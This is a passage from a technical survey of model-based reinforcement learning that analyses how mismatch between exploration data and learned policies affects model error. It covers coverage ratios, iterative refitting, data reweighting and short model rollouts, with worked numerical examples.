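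The comparator's ratio, c(pi'), measures how well the exploration distribution covers the policy that the agent is meant to match. No method can be guaranteed to compete with a policy that spends most of its time where there is little data, so dependence on this ratio is unavoidable. An experimenter can improve the coverage, for example by sampling near an expert's demonstrations.

The main risk comes from the learned policy's ratio, c(pi_Q). Planning finds pi_Q only after the model is fitted, so a guarantee given in advance must use the largest ratio of any policy that planning might return. Uehara and Sun therefore list Batch among the methods that need full coverage, meaning a finite ratio for every policy.

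In the ramp example with g = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 10. If the comparator has a ratio of 2 and the learned policy a ratio of 500, the trajectory bound limits the model's error in the comparator's return to 0.95. For the learned policy the bound is 15, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 10.

Ross and Bagnell conclude that a uniform exploration distribution, where possible, is often best for Batch. The ratio is then at most the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Uniform sampling usually needs a simulator that can start in any state. If the experimenter can only run a base policy from the usual starting states, c(pi_Q) can be infinite, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the base policy that produced the data.

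In their helicopter simulation, Batch's success depended on the exploration distribution. They gave Batch three kinds of data: states and actions near the desired trajectory with added noise, runs of an expert controller, and runs of that controller with noise in its commands. On the hovering task, with and without a control delay, only one of the three led Batch to a good policy.

### Why planning makes the mismatch adversarial

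A learned kernel can suffer from covariate shift, a common problem in machine learning in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and use while the correct outputs follow the same rule. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs may meet photographs taken at night. Similarly, a change of policy changes the kernel's inputs but not the environment's transition probabilities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the shift affects both the states that the policy reaches and the actions that it takes there.

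In model-based reinforcement learning, the new inputs depend on the model's mistakes, because planning favours policies that the model overvalues. This differs from using a classifier at night after training it on daytime images, where the change in inputs doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose a delivery robot has taken one familiar route 10,000 times, arriving on time in 60 per cent of trips. It has also tried 200 other routes twice each, and each of these has a 10 per cent chance of getting it there on time. The model is a frequency table, smoothed by adding half a trip to the count for each outcome. It therefore predicts a success rate of 2.5/3, or 83 per cent, for a route that happened to work both times.

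An unfamiliar route chosen before anyone sees the data has a 1 per cent chance of looking better than the familiar route. But the planner compares all 200, and the chance that at least one looks better is 87 per cent. If one does, the robot takes a route that works one time in ten. The KL loss averages only about 0.004 nats over data sets of this kind, because the unfamiliar routes make up less than 4 per cent of the data. The learned policy's coverage ratio is 5,200. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave that ratio unchanged, but it would include 20 trips on each unfamiliar route, which would make such a mistake extremely unlikely.

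If the model underrates a good route, the robot avoids it and never discovers the mistake. Among misjudged routes, it takes only the overrated ones, so the errors it encounters are a biased sample of the model's errors.

Dann and colleagues describe the worst case as a reinforcement learning problem. They keep the real environment but replace the reward at each state-action pair with the model's one-step error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The highest return that any policy can achieve in this problem, multiplied by g and by a limit on how fast values change with distance, bounds the model's error in predicting any policy's return. They call the worst-case policy an error-seeking agent. Because this is only an upper bound, a policy that accumulates a lot of error can still have an accurately predicted return, since errors can cancel or fall between states of equal value. An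 ordinary planner also favors only the errors that raise its predicted return.

Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. As a baseline, they let a standard reward-maximising algorithm collect a million steps of data, fitted a Gaussian model by maximum likelihood, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. On three of four control tasks, including a pendulum, the new policy failed to achieve meaningful performance in the original environment. The data may well have covered good behaviour, since the agent that collected them was learning to earn reward, but a policy trained from scratch in the model can visit states that the data don't cover.

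*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes the fitted model as undefined where there are no data. A program still has to return something there, and the choice affects the plan. The tabular estimate in the survey by Luo and colleagues makes every next state equally likely after an untried state-action pair and assigns that pair the lowest possible reward, which discourages the planner from choosing it. A neural network extrapolates, and the result depends on its initial weights. In the long-horizon paper, an ensemble of models trained on data from one of two available actions disagreed about ten times as much on the untried action as on the tried one.

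### Coverage inside the model

The mirror form of the simulation lemma averages the error over the policy's occupancy in the model. The argument for the coverage ratio works there too, with c_model as the largest ratio of that occupancy to mu. Since both bounds hold, the smaller ratio is enough:

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g·R/(1 − g)² · √( min(c, c_model) · L_mu(Q) / 2 )

Jiang draws attention to this alternative. Current analyses require coverage in the true environment, which the agent cannot check. The learned model is known, so the agent can run a candidate policy in it and count how often it visits each state. The check also requires mu, which is easy to obtain if the experimenter chose the exploration distribution and hard if the data are logged runs in a continuous state space. For the delivery robot, c_model is also 5,200, so this check would reveal the problem before the robot set out.

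The two ratios can differ enormously. In one of Jiang's examples, the real environment is a chain with a single state per step, and the agent moves left or right at random while collecting data. A policy that always moves right visits only states that the data cover, and its ratio in the real environment is 2. The wrong model gives each sequence of past moves its own state and predicts a reward of 100 for always moving right, when the true reward is 0. In this model, the policy immediately enters states that never occur in the real environment, so c_model is infinite.

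Maximum likelihood rejects the wrong model at once because the model predicts next states that the data contradict. A loss that replays the recorded actions in the model and compares only the rewards can detect the mistake only if the data include a run that goes right at every step. With 30 steps, that happens about once in a billion runs. Such a loss can still miss the mistake when the data cover what the policy visits in the true environment, but requiring the data to cover what the policy visits in the model would rule out this example.

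The two ratios can also differ when a model merges states. Suppose two junctions, x1 and x2, each supply about half of the data, and the model treats them as one state. From x1 the robot always returns to x1. From x2 it moves to a yard, which makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, and stays there. A robot that starts at x1 never reaches the yard, and its true ratio is about 2. In the merged model, it moves from the junction to the yard with probability one half at each step. With g = 0.9, it spends 82 per cent of its simulated time in the yard, so c_model is about 820. If every state gives the same reward, merging the junctions does not distort any true value, but the model's estimate of the return relies on the few transitions recorded in the yard.

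Recent work on policy evaluation supports measuring coverage this way for some methods. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies a least-squares method that estimates a policy's values as a weighted sum of features. If the features only record which group a state belongs to, the method gives the same answer as a frequency-table model of the groups. The paper bounds the method's error using a measure of coverage in the compressed version of the real dynamics that the features induce, as in the merged junctions. This measure reduces to the usual one in the real environment if the class of value functions is closed under one-step backups, meaning that adding the reward to the discounted expected next value never leads outside the class. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) extends the idea to value functions that are not linear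 in known features.

### What a held-out loss can show

Held-out transitions from mu show which of two models predicts better on average under mu. They provide little evidence about the models' accuracy on state-action pairs that are rare under mu, even if the policy visits those pairs often.

In the ramp example, the probability that 1,000 held-out transitions don't include the turn is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If they include it once, it raises the average negative log-likelihood by about 0.001 nats. If the other transitions are as random as those on the slippery ground, where the agent slipped with probability 0.2, the sampling noise in the held-out average is about 0.018 nats, which is much too large to notice the error.

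A held-out test that finds no transitions of a given type still gives some information if the coverage ratio is small. Suppose the experimenter names the type in advance and none of the 1,000 held-out transitions belongs to it. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the type makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the training distribution mu, and a policy with a coverage ratio of 10 spends at most 3 per cent of its time on such transitions. For a ratio of 500, the same calculation gives 150 per cent, so it sets no limit.

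Many real data sets contain rare state-action pairs. The long-horizon paper measured how much the members of an ensemble disagreed at the pairs recorded in standard benchmarks. In most benchmarks, the disagreement was highest at rare pairs and had a long tail, which an average over the data set hides.

Held-out transitions from the learned policy's runs would be a far more revealing test of the model. In the ramp example, about half of them would come from the turn. But collecting them means running the policy in the real environment, where it may be unsafe. Ross and Bagnell's iterative algorithm does collect such data, and repeatedly plans, gathers transitions and refits the model.

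### How mu chooses the errors under misspecification

If the class contains the true kernel, more data eventually correct the model's error at a rare state-action pair, provided that mu can produce that pair. Under misspecification, some error remains however much data there is, and where it remains depends on mu. Suppose the class for the ramp robot contains only two models, one slightly wrong everywhere and the other wrong only at the turn.

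| Model | KL loss on the data | KL loss for the policy that is often at the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats off at every pair | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exact, except 0.99 nats off at the turn | 0.00099 | 0.495 |

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the second model because its loss on the training data is 1% lower. But on the states this policy visits, the second model's KL loss is almost 500 times the first model's.

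Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that the same thing happens in regression with squared error. They assume that some predictor in the class is within a small distance b of the truth at every input. Even with infinite data, least squares can select another predictor whose squared error after the shift is almost c · b², while the good predictor's is at most b². With b = 0.05 and c = 100, these are 0.25 and 0.0025. They call this misspecification amplification. Their construction also has just two predictors, and the bad one concentrates its errors on inputs that are rare in training and common after the shift. The fitting rule causes the amplification, and they give another rule that avoids it without knowing the new distribution, by comparing two predictors only where their predictions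 differ substantially.

Dann and colleagues measured the effect of biased data on models of five simulated control tasks. They trained the models by least squares on data that under-represented difficult regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, and tested them over the whole state space. The error in the difficult regions exceeded the overall error on every task. It was more than three times as large for the pendulum but only about 1 per cent larger for the running robot HalfCheetah.

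Mu can matter even when the model class contains no bad outlier. In the earlier slip example, the model had only one slip probability, and fitting it to data that came 90 per cent from firm ground gave 0.12. Its KL loss is 0.013 nats on those data, but 0.115 nats for a policy that stays on slippery ground. If all the data came from slippery ground, the same class would fit that policy's transitions exactly but would be wrong on firm ground.

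## Can the mismatch be removed by collecting or reweighting data?

An experimenter who can run the learned policy in the real environment can add the resulting transitions to the training set and refit the model. Otherwise, the experimenter may still be able to reweight the old data to resemble the states and actions the policy will visit. Both remedies change the training distribution mu and leave the KL loss unchanged.

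### Refitting after every policy

Control engineers have long worked in a loop: they fit a model, test the resulting controller, and collect more data where it fails. Ross and Bagnell turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee by extending DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning method from 2011. Each round has three steps:

1. Plan in the current model to get a policy pi_i.
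2. Collect a batch of transitions. For each one, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a state-action pair from the exploration distribution mu and observe the next state. On tails, run pi_i from the usual starting states, stop with probability 1 − g after each step, and record the last transition, which makes its state-action pair a draw from the occupancy of pi_i.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the whole set.

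At the end, the experimenter keeps either the best policy in the sequence or a mixture that picks one of the policies at random before each run.

The Batch method from the last section fits the model once, and its bound contains the learned policy's coverage ratio because that policy may go where mu has little data. In the iterative algorithm, half of round i's data come from pi_i itself. Let TV_mu be the average total variation between P and the round's model over mu, and TV_i the same average over the occupancy of pi_i. The two-gap argument bounds the shortfall of pi_i against a comparator pi' by

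e_i + g·R/(1 − g)² · ( c(pi') · TV_mu + TV_i )

where e_i is the planning error. No ratio multiplies TV_i, which is already an average over the right states. Since c(pi') is at least 1, the bracket is at most c(pi') · (TV_mu + TV_i), and that sum is twice the average total variation over the round's half-and-half data. The factor in front of the model error is therefore 2 · c(pi'), where Batch has c(pi') + c(pi_Q). With ratios of 2 and 500, it falls from 502 to 4.

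The planner needs the model before it can produce pi_i, so the model in round i was not trained on the data on which this bound evaluates it, and its error there may be large. Online learning deals with this situation. A learner commits to a prediction, then sees the outcome and incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. (This differs from a policy's regret, which compares returns.) A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero for any sequence of outcomes.

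For the log loss and a class of N candidate kernels, one such learner predicts with a weighted average of the candidates, weighting each in proportion to the probability it gave to all the transitions so far. This average gives the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that any single candidate gives it, so the learner's total negative log-likelihood exceeds the best candidate's by at most ln N. With a million candidates, that is 13.8 nats in total, however many transitions the learner sees.

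The learner and the best candidate face the same transitions, so the entropy of the true kernel cancels and the same limit applies to the KL loss in expectation. Pinsker's inequality then gives the main result:

average shortfall against pi' ≤ e + 2 · c(pi') · g·R/(1 − g)² · √( (k + regret per transition) / 2 )

Here e is the average planning error and k is the smallest KL loss that any one kernel in the class reaches on the pooled data. More rounds shrink the regret but not the other terms. No method can remove the comparator's ratio. Under misspecification, k also remains, and its value depends on which policies the algorithm tried, since they produced half of the data.

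Of the two models in the ramp example, the one that is exact everywhere except at the turn fit data from mu better. Suppose planning in this model produces the policy that spends half its time at the turn. About a quarter of the next batch then comes from the turn, and the model's average KL loss on that batch is 0.248 nats, compared with 0.001 for the other model. A hundred transitions are enough for the KL loss to select the other model instead.

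As Ross and Bagnell describe the guarantee, either the algorithm finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the pooled data. Batch training can produce a bad policy even when its training error is low. In a noisy environment, however, the entropy floor on the loss is unknown, so it is hard to confirm that k is the cause when the algorithm fails.

The even split matters too. Atkeson and Schaal in 1997, and Abbeel and Ng in 2005, also refitted models on data from their own controllers, but they used expert demonstrations only in the first round. Later data then outnumber the demonstrations, and a model from a misspecified class will lose accuracy on the expert's states to fit the learner's. The model may undervalue the expert's behaviour, so that the planner never tries it. If exploration data make up a share w of the total, the factor 2 · c(pi') becomes the larger of c(pi')/w and 1/(1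 − w). With a share of 1 per cent, the factor is 100 · c(pi').

The drawback is that the experimenter has to plan in every round and run immature policies in the real environment. The model often changes little between rounds, so planning can start from the previous round's solution. The guarantee also doesn't cover the last policy unless the occupancies converge over the rounds, although in Ross and Bagnell's experiments the last policy usually performed as well as any other.

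### Helicopters and neural networks

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. One task was to hover while random forces and torques pushed the helicopter, with or without a one-step delay in the controls. The other was the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. All the models were linear, so the model class was misspecified, and the delay made this worse because the current state no longer determined the dynamics. For hovering, each method collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, each method collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

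The iterative algorithm beat Batch with each of the three exploration distributions and, given enough rounds, produced controllers that flew the helicopter well with all of them. In hovering, it also eventually outperformed the expert controller, which came from a linear approximation to the true dynamics at the hover point. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, so a linear model fitted to the states it visited worked better. Abbeel's method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled. The methods used equal amounts of data and the same kind of model, so the difference comes from where the data were collected.

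The idea does not always carry over to neural networks. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts the next state in the latent space of a pretrained image encoder, and planned by gradient descent on the action sequence. As in DAgger, they ran the planned actions in the true simulator, added the resulting trajectories to the data and fine-tuned the model. This did not improve gradient-based planning on the three tasks with fast enough simulators.

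Their explanation is that the predicted cost, as a function of the actions, stayed as rough as before. A small prediction error can still have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01 · sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope in the action a reaches 10. A planner that follows gradients can get stuck in such ripples no matter how well the data cover its states. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, that failure would be part of the planning error e, which they assume to be small. Training on slightly perturbed states and actions, with each perturbation chosen to raise the loss, did help. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat a standard sampling-based planner in a tenth of the time.

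Even so, mixing policy data with broader data is now routine. *Back on Track* (2026), which corrects robot policies at deployment, trains its model on the policy's own runs and on "play" data that cover more actions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) recommends running the planner in the real environment and fine-tuning the model on a mixture of data that includes the failures.

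### Reweighting old data

Without new data, the direct remedy is to multiply each transition's log loss by d/mu, the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the sampling distribution at that state-action pair. The weighted average then has the same expected value as the loss under d. But if a few transitions carry most of the weight, the average is about as noisy as one from a much smaller sample drawn from d, whose size is n divided by the mean of d/mu under d. In the ramp example that mean is about 250, so an average over 10,000 weighted transitions is about as noisy as one over 40 transitions from d. Reweighting also can't correct for pairs that the policy visits but mu never produces.

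Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model class. Weights mostly add noise in the realisable case, but under misspecification they determine where the remaining error falls. In the ramp example, they would select the model that is slightly wrong everywhere, which is the better one for this policy.

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, apply a rougher version of this idea to agents that alternate between collecting data and improving a policy. These agents usually train the model on a uniform sample of stored transitions from all their past policies, but use it to simulate only the current one. In experiments with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a widely used method of this kind, they found that models with low error on all the stored data could have much higher error on fresh data from the current policy. Training the model to convergence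 did not noticeably close the gap.

Their method weights each past policy in inverse proportion to its distance from the current one. The distance is the total variation between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over all stored states and estimated through Pinsker's inequality. The current policy is at distance zero from itself, so it gets a separate weight, which is either a fraction alpha of the past policies' total weight or the largest single weight among them, whichever is greater. The model trains by maximum likelihood on transitions sampled according to these weights.

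Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues bound the gap between real and simulated performance by the sum of three terms: the model's total variation error over the current policy's occupancy, a weighted average of how far past policies differ from the current one, and a term for old simulated data. The second term motivates the method, but for a given model the real gap does not depend on the weights. They enter the bound because the proof assumes that the model fits the weighted mixture of past policies almost perfectly. The bound also has no term for sample size, so minimising it would put all the weight on the policies closest to the current one. The researchers reject this because each policy contributes too few transitions to learn from.

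Suppose the data come from 100 policies with 1,000 transitions each, and the current policy gets half the weight while the rest share the other half equally. The 100,000 transitions are then equivalent to about 4,000 equally weighted ones. With all the weight on the current policy, they would be equivalent to 1,000.

Measuring the distance between policies by their actions is another weak point. Two policies that differ only at one junction, out of a hundred equally common states, have an average distance of at most 0.01, but they may visit entirely different states afterwards. The paper uses action distance because occupancies are hard to estimate from few samples, and assumes that action distance usually correlates with the difference in occupancies.

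On six simulated robot tasks with eight seeds, the method needed fewer real steps than MBPO and other rivals on five tasks and was competitive on the sixth. On two of them it needed up to half as many. Training took at most about an hour longer. On three tasks, the comparison also included a simpler rule that lets a transition's weight decay with age, at several decay rates:

| Task | MBPO, uniform sampling | Best decay rate | Weights by policy distance |
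|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

The entries are returns, so higher is better. Decay by age recovers between 30 and 60 per cent of the gain, depending on the task, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from favouring recent data. The rest is a sizeable improvement for so little extra work.

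In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) has the opposite worry. A good policy visits few states, and a model that trains mostly on those is of little use when the environment changes. Balloch therefore lets the model train more often on transitions that it has rarely used or that still have a high loss. High loss alone would be a poor guide because it includes the entropy floor, so a learner that seeks it out would keep returning to transitions that stay unpredictable, such as static on a television screen. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues make the opposite trade-off, and warn that their method may do badly on tasks that need exploration.

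### Seeking out the model's errors

Dann and colleagues treat model learning as a game over T rounds. In each round a policy player picks a policy pi_t, the model player answers with a kernel Q_t, and the model player pays the expected negative log-likelihood of Q_t over the occupancy of pi_t. With occupancies that sum to one, their theorem reads

average of |J_P(pi_t) − J_Qt(pi_t)| ≤ g·R/(1 − g)² · √( (m + regret per round) / 2 )

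where m is the smallest average negative log-likelihood that any one kernel in the class reaches. No coverage ratio appears, because the loss for each policy is an average over that policy's own occupancy. In return, the theorem covers only the policies that the policy player actually picked. It protects against the worst policy only if the policy player can find it.

The quantity under the root ought to be a KL loss. The proof in the paper's Appendix B reaches the KL loss by Pinsker's inequality, rewrites it as the negative log-likelihood minus the entropy of the true kernel, and then drops the entropy because it is never negative for discrete states. The resulting bound is valid but nearly useless in a noisy environment. On the slippery ground from earlier, where the agent slips with probability 0.2, a perfect model has a negative log-likelihood of 0.500 nats. At g = 0.9 and with rewards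 up to 1, the bound for that model is 90 · √0.25 = 45, although no return exceeds 10. The entropy would have to be below 0.025 nats for the bound to be less than 10. In continuous spaces the entropy can be negative, so it can't be dropped, and the appendix uses the KL loss there instead.

Ross and Bagnell fix this by subtracting the entropy from the losses of the learner and the best kernel in the class, since it is the same for both. This replaces m with the smallest average KL loss, and the bound then goes to zero for a realisable class and a no-regret learner.

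The algorithm in the experiments replaces the log loss with a Wasserstein critic, a function trained to score real next states above simulated ones. The critic also guides data collection, because the data-collecting policy's reward is an equal mixture of the task reward and the difference between the critic's scores for the real and simulated next states. The task reward keeps the policy from wasting samples on, for example, the chaotic motion of a robot that has fallen over. The score difference is a better guide than the log loss because it averages to zero when the model is exact, even if the environment is as noisy as television static.

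One set of experiments measured prediction error on the five simulated control tasks from the last section. The initial data under-represented the difficult, or "sensitive", regions, but the algorithm could sample the simulator anywhere. The table shows root-mean-square errors averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Likelihood, everywhere | Error-seeking, everywhere | Likelihood, sensitive regions | Error-seeking, sensitive regions |
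|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

Errors in the sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On Pendulum, the average error rose by more than a third because improving accuracy in the sensitive regions reduced it in the easy ones.

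These numbers do not show that the critic is a better loss than the likelihood. The likelihood baseline trained only on the biased initial data, while the other method kept adding samples from regions where it was failing. Least squares on the same added samples might have done as well, but Dann and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Heavy weights also performed worse in the Hopper experiments. With the weights on the new samples capped at 3, the error in the sensitive regions fell from the baseline's 0.140 to 0.077. With weights of up to 10, it fell only a third as much, to 0.119, and varied much more between seeds.

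In the other experiment, described in the last section, policies trained only inside the baseline's simulator failed on three of four tasks. With a million steps of error-seeking data instead, the new policies came close to the best achievable return on all four.

This is the stronger result, and it is even more clearly about data. According to the paper's implementation notes, the critic-trained model only guides collection, and the final simulator is a second model trained on the collected data with the log loss. Both simulators in the comparison are therefore likelihood models, but they were trained on different data. The baseline's collector sought only task reward, so, as Balloch would predict, it probably visited few states outside those of a competent policy. Ross and Bagnell's half-and-half mixture would have been a fairer baseline, and it takes less compute because it doesn't train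 a separate agent to look for errors.

### Is likelihood training slower?

Dann and colleagues also argue that likelihood training learns too slowly for control. A standard no-regret learner has a regret per round of about 1/√T after T rounds, so its KL loss falls at that rate. By Pinsker's inequality, this guarantees only that total variation falls as T^(−1/4), whereas training directly on total variation would give 1/√T. At these rates, halving the error would take sixteen times as many rounds with likelihood training and four times as many with direct training.

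This contrasts with the earlier guarantee for maximum likelihood, where the squared Hellinger distance falls as 1/n and total variation therefore falls as 1/√n. That guarantee assumes that the class contains the true kernel. Under the same assumption, the weighted-average learner has a total regret of at most ln N, so its average KL loss is at most ln(N)/T and its total variation again falls as 1/√T. With a million candidates and 10,000 rounds of one transition each, the average total variation is at most about 0.026. The learner's bounds hold for any policies, even adversarially chosen ones, because the policy player controls which state-action pairs come up but not what happens next.

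The appendix supports the slower rate with a proof in which the adversary does control what happens next. In each round, the true probability of an event is 3/4 with small probability q and 1/4 otherwise, and the learner must predict it with a single number. Likelihood training learns the mean, 1/4 + q/2, and total variation training learns the median, 1/4. The average total variation from the true distribution is q − q² for the mean and q/2 for the median.

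A real environment has only one kernel, so this situation can arise only if the model class must give the same prediction for state-action pairs that behave differently, which is misspecification. The T^(−1/4) rate arises because q shrinks as T^(−1/4). If q stays at 1/4, the excess stays at 0.0625 however large T is. The example therefore shows a lasting difference between two compromises, not slower convergence to the truth. According to Appendix B, likelihood training incurs no penalty when all the data come from one fixed distribution.

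Dann and colleagues add that neural networks can't reach the faster rate in practice, because training them is a non-convex problem with millions of parameters. That may be so, but their own 1/√T rate also assumes a no-regret learner, and non-convexity undermines that assumption just as much.

A smaller total variation also doesn't guarantee a better prediction of the return. Suppose the event is a slip, each slip reduces the agent's reward on the next step by one, and the two kinds of ground come up at random with q = 0.1 whatever the agent does. The likelihood model assigns slipping a probability of 0.30 everywhere. This is wrong on both kinds of ground, but the errors cancel, so the model predicts the return exactly. The total variation model assigns 0.25 everywhere. Its average total variation is lower (0.05 against 0.09), but with a discount factor of g = 0.9 it overestimates the return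 by 0.45.

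## How can a policy be optimised in a model that is accurate only in places?

An agent with a fixed data set cannot improve its model's coverage, but it can limit how it uses the model. It can end simulated runs before they stray far from recorded states. It can also plan over a set of plausible kernels instead of only the best-fitting one.

### Measuring the shift by the change in policy

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, measure the mismatch between data and policy by how far the policy itself has moved. The data come from an old policy pi_D, and the agent wants to evaluate a new policy pi. The model error m is the average total variation between P and Q over the states that pi_D visits, at the time step where this average is largest. The policy divergence u is the largest total variation, over all states, between the action probabilities of pi and pi_D. Their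 first theorem is

J_P(pi) ≥ J_Q(pi) − [ 2g·R·(m + 2u)/(1 − g)² + 4R·u/(1 − g) ]

If the new policy's return in the model exceeds the old policy's true return by more than the bracketed term, the new policy is better in the real environment. The proof first compares pi with pi_D in the real environment, then pi_D in the real environment with pi in the model. Both comparisons include an error term for the change of policy, so u appears twice as often as m.

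At g = 0.99 and R = 1, a model error of 0.01 with no change of policy gives a penalty of 198, although no return exceeds 100. This is twice the older simulation bound of 99, because the proof has the same avoidable factor of 2 as Luo and colleagues' bound. A policy change of u = 0.01 with a perfect model gives an even larger penalty of 400.

Policy divergence is easier to compute than the coverage ratio, because the agent knows the new policy and can compare it with the old one without estimating occupancies. It also stays finite when the coverage ratio is infinite. But the bound must cover the worst case for every changed action. The state distributions of the two policies could differ by a total variation of t·u after t steps, and improving the model does not reduce this part of the penalty. Because u is a maximum over states, it is already 1 for a policy that matches pi_D at every state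 but one, where it takes an action that pi_D never takes there.

Several lemmas in the appendix mistakenly state the condition on the model as a limit on the KL divergence, but their proofs require a limit on total variation. Total variation can be several times larger than a small KL divergence, so using the KL loss as m would understate the penalty.

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) applies this theorem to fixed data. Its method, BREMEN, first trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, then improves it inside an ensemble of models in small steps, each limited to a KL divergence of d from the previous policy. By Pinsker's inequality, T such steps add at most T·√(d/2) to u. With d = 0.01, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation, after 15 steps. The practical algorithm also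 limits only the average divergence over simulated states. The theory therefore guarantees little for long training, but the method worked. It learned four simulated robot tasks from scratch while changing the data-collecting policy only 5 to 10 times, and it learned from fixed sets of 50,000 to 100,000 transitions, where earlier methods needed a million. Starting from the imitated policy also worked better than an explicit penalty on KL divergence.

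### Short rollouts from recorded states

The first theorem lets the simulated run continue to the end, so errors have the whole horizon in which to accumulate. Janner and colleagues shorten it with a branched rollout, which starts from a state that the old policy really visited and follows the new policy in the model for only k steps. Let J_branch be the return of a run that follows pi_D in the real environment up to the branch point and pi in the model afterwards. Their second theorem is

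J_P(pi) ≥ J_branch(pi) − 2R · [ g^(k+1)·u/(1 − g)² + (g^k + 2)·u/(1 − g) + k·(m + 2u)/(1 − g) ]

Each extra rollout step reduces the terms with g^k by a total of 2R·g^k·u/(1 − g) but increases the last term by 2R·(m + 2u)/(1 − g). Since g^k is at most 1, the increase is always at least twice the reduction, so the bound is lowest at k = 0. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the model should not be used at all, as Janner and colleagues point out.

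The culprit is the expression m + 2u, which assumes that the model's error grows as fast as it possibly could when the policy changes. The third theorem replaces it with m', the model's actual error on the states that the new policy reaches. The penalty then simplifies to

2R/(1 − g) · [ g^k·u/(1 − g) + k·m' ]

and an extra step pays for itself as long as m' is below g^k·u. Rollouts of some length are therefore worthwhile whenever m' is below u. The main text defines m' on the old policy's states, but the appendix uses the new policy's, which is what the proof requires.

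To estimate the remaining term, m', the researchers trained a model on data from pi_D, continued optimising the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's loss on every intermediate policy. The loss rose with the KL divergence from pi_D, as expected. With more training data, the loss started lower and rose more slowly. They propose estimating m' as m plus the measured slope times u.

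Suppose m = 0.02, u = 0.1 and the slope is 0.3. Then m' is 0.05, and with g = 0.99 the best length is 69 steps. The penalty at that length is about 1,690, compared with 2,000 without the model, while the largest possible return is 100. So the third theorem supports using the model, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement or give a sensible length.

The experiment also does not estimate the quantity in the theorem's bound, which is defined in terms of total variation. Its slope relates the model's training loss to a KL divergence between policies. The benchmark tasks simulate deterministic physics, where a Gaussian model has a total variation of 1 from the truth at every state, however accurate its mean. The slope is still useful evidence that neural network models generalise to nearby policies.

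The resulting algorithm is MBPO, discussed in the last section. It uses maximum likelihood to fit an ensemble of seven neural networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian over the next state and reward. For every real step, it draws 400 states uniformly from all the recorded ones and runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each, picking a network at random at every step. It then trains the policy on the simulated transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also learns a value function, making 20 to 40 updates per real step. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, k grows from 1 to 15 during training.

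On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Running SAC with as many updates but no model sped it up only marginally, so the simulated data matter. Rollout length matters less, since on Hopper rollouts fixed at one step (k = 1) kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but gave worse results than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate. The trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated on Hopper. Across tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas a policy that exploited the model's errors would get higher returns in the model than in the real environment.

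Even with short rollouts, model errors affect the values over the full horizon. SAC learns the value of a state from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a value function trained on one-step rollouts still adds up rewards over the whole run. In the two-state example, the model wrongly moves the agent from A to B with probability 0.01. At g = 0.99, one-step rollouts from A and B, with updates run to convergence, give A a value of 50.25, the same as full simulated runs would give, while the true value is 100. The branched-rollout theorems do not cover this effect, because J_branch is the return of a run, not the output of a learned value function. Short rollouts do limit how far the agent moves from recorded states, and hence how often it queries the model where it has no data.

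### Stopping where the ensemble disagrees

A fixed schedule treats the model as equally reliable everywhere at a given stage of training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each rollout continue until it reaches a state where the model is uncertain. Its method, MACURA, measures uncertainty by how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. KL divergence from each network to the whole ensemble would be a natural measure, but it has no closed form, so MACURA averages a related divergence over all pairs of networks. A rollout stops when this disagreement passes a threshold, or after 10 steps. The threshold is a running average of the 95th percentile of disagreement at the first step of past rollouts, multiplied by a scaling factor that the user tunes for each task.

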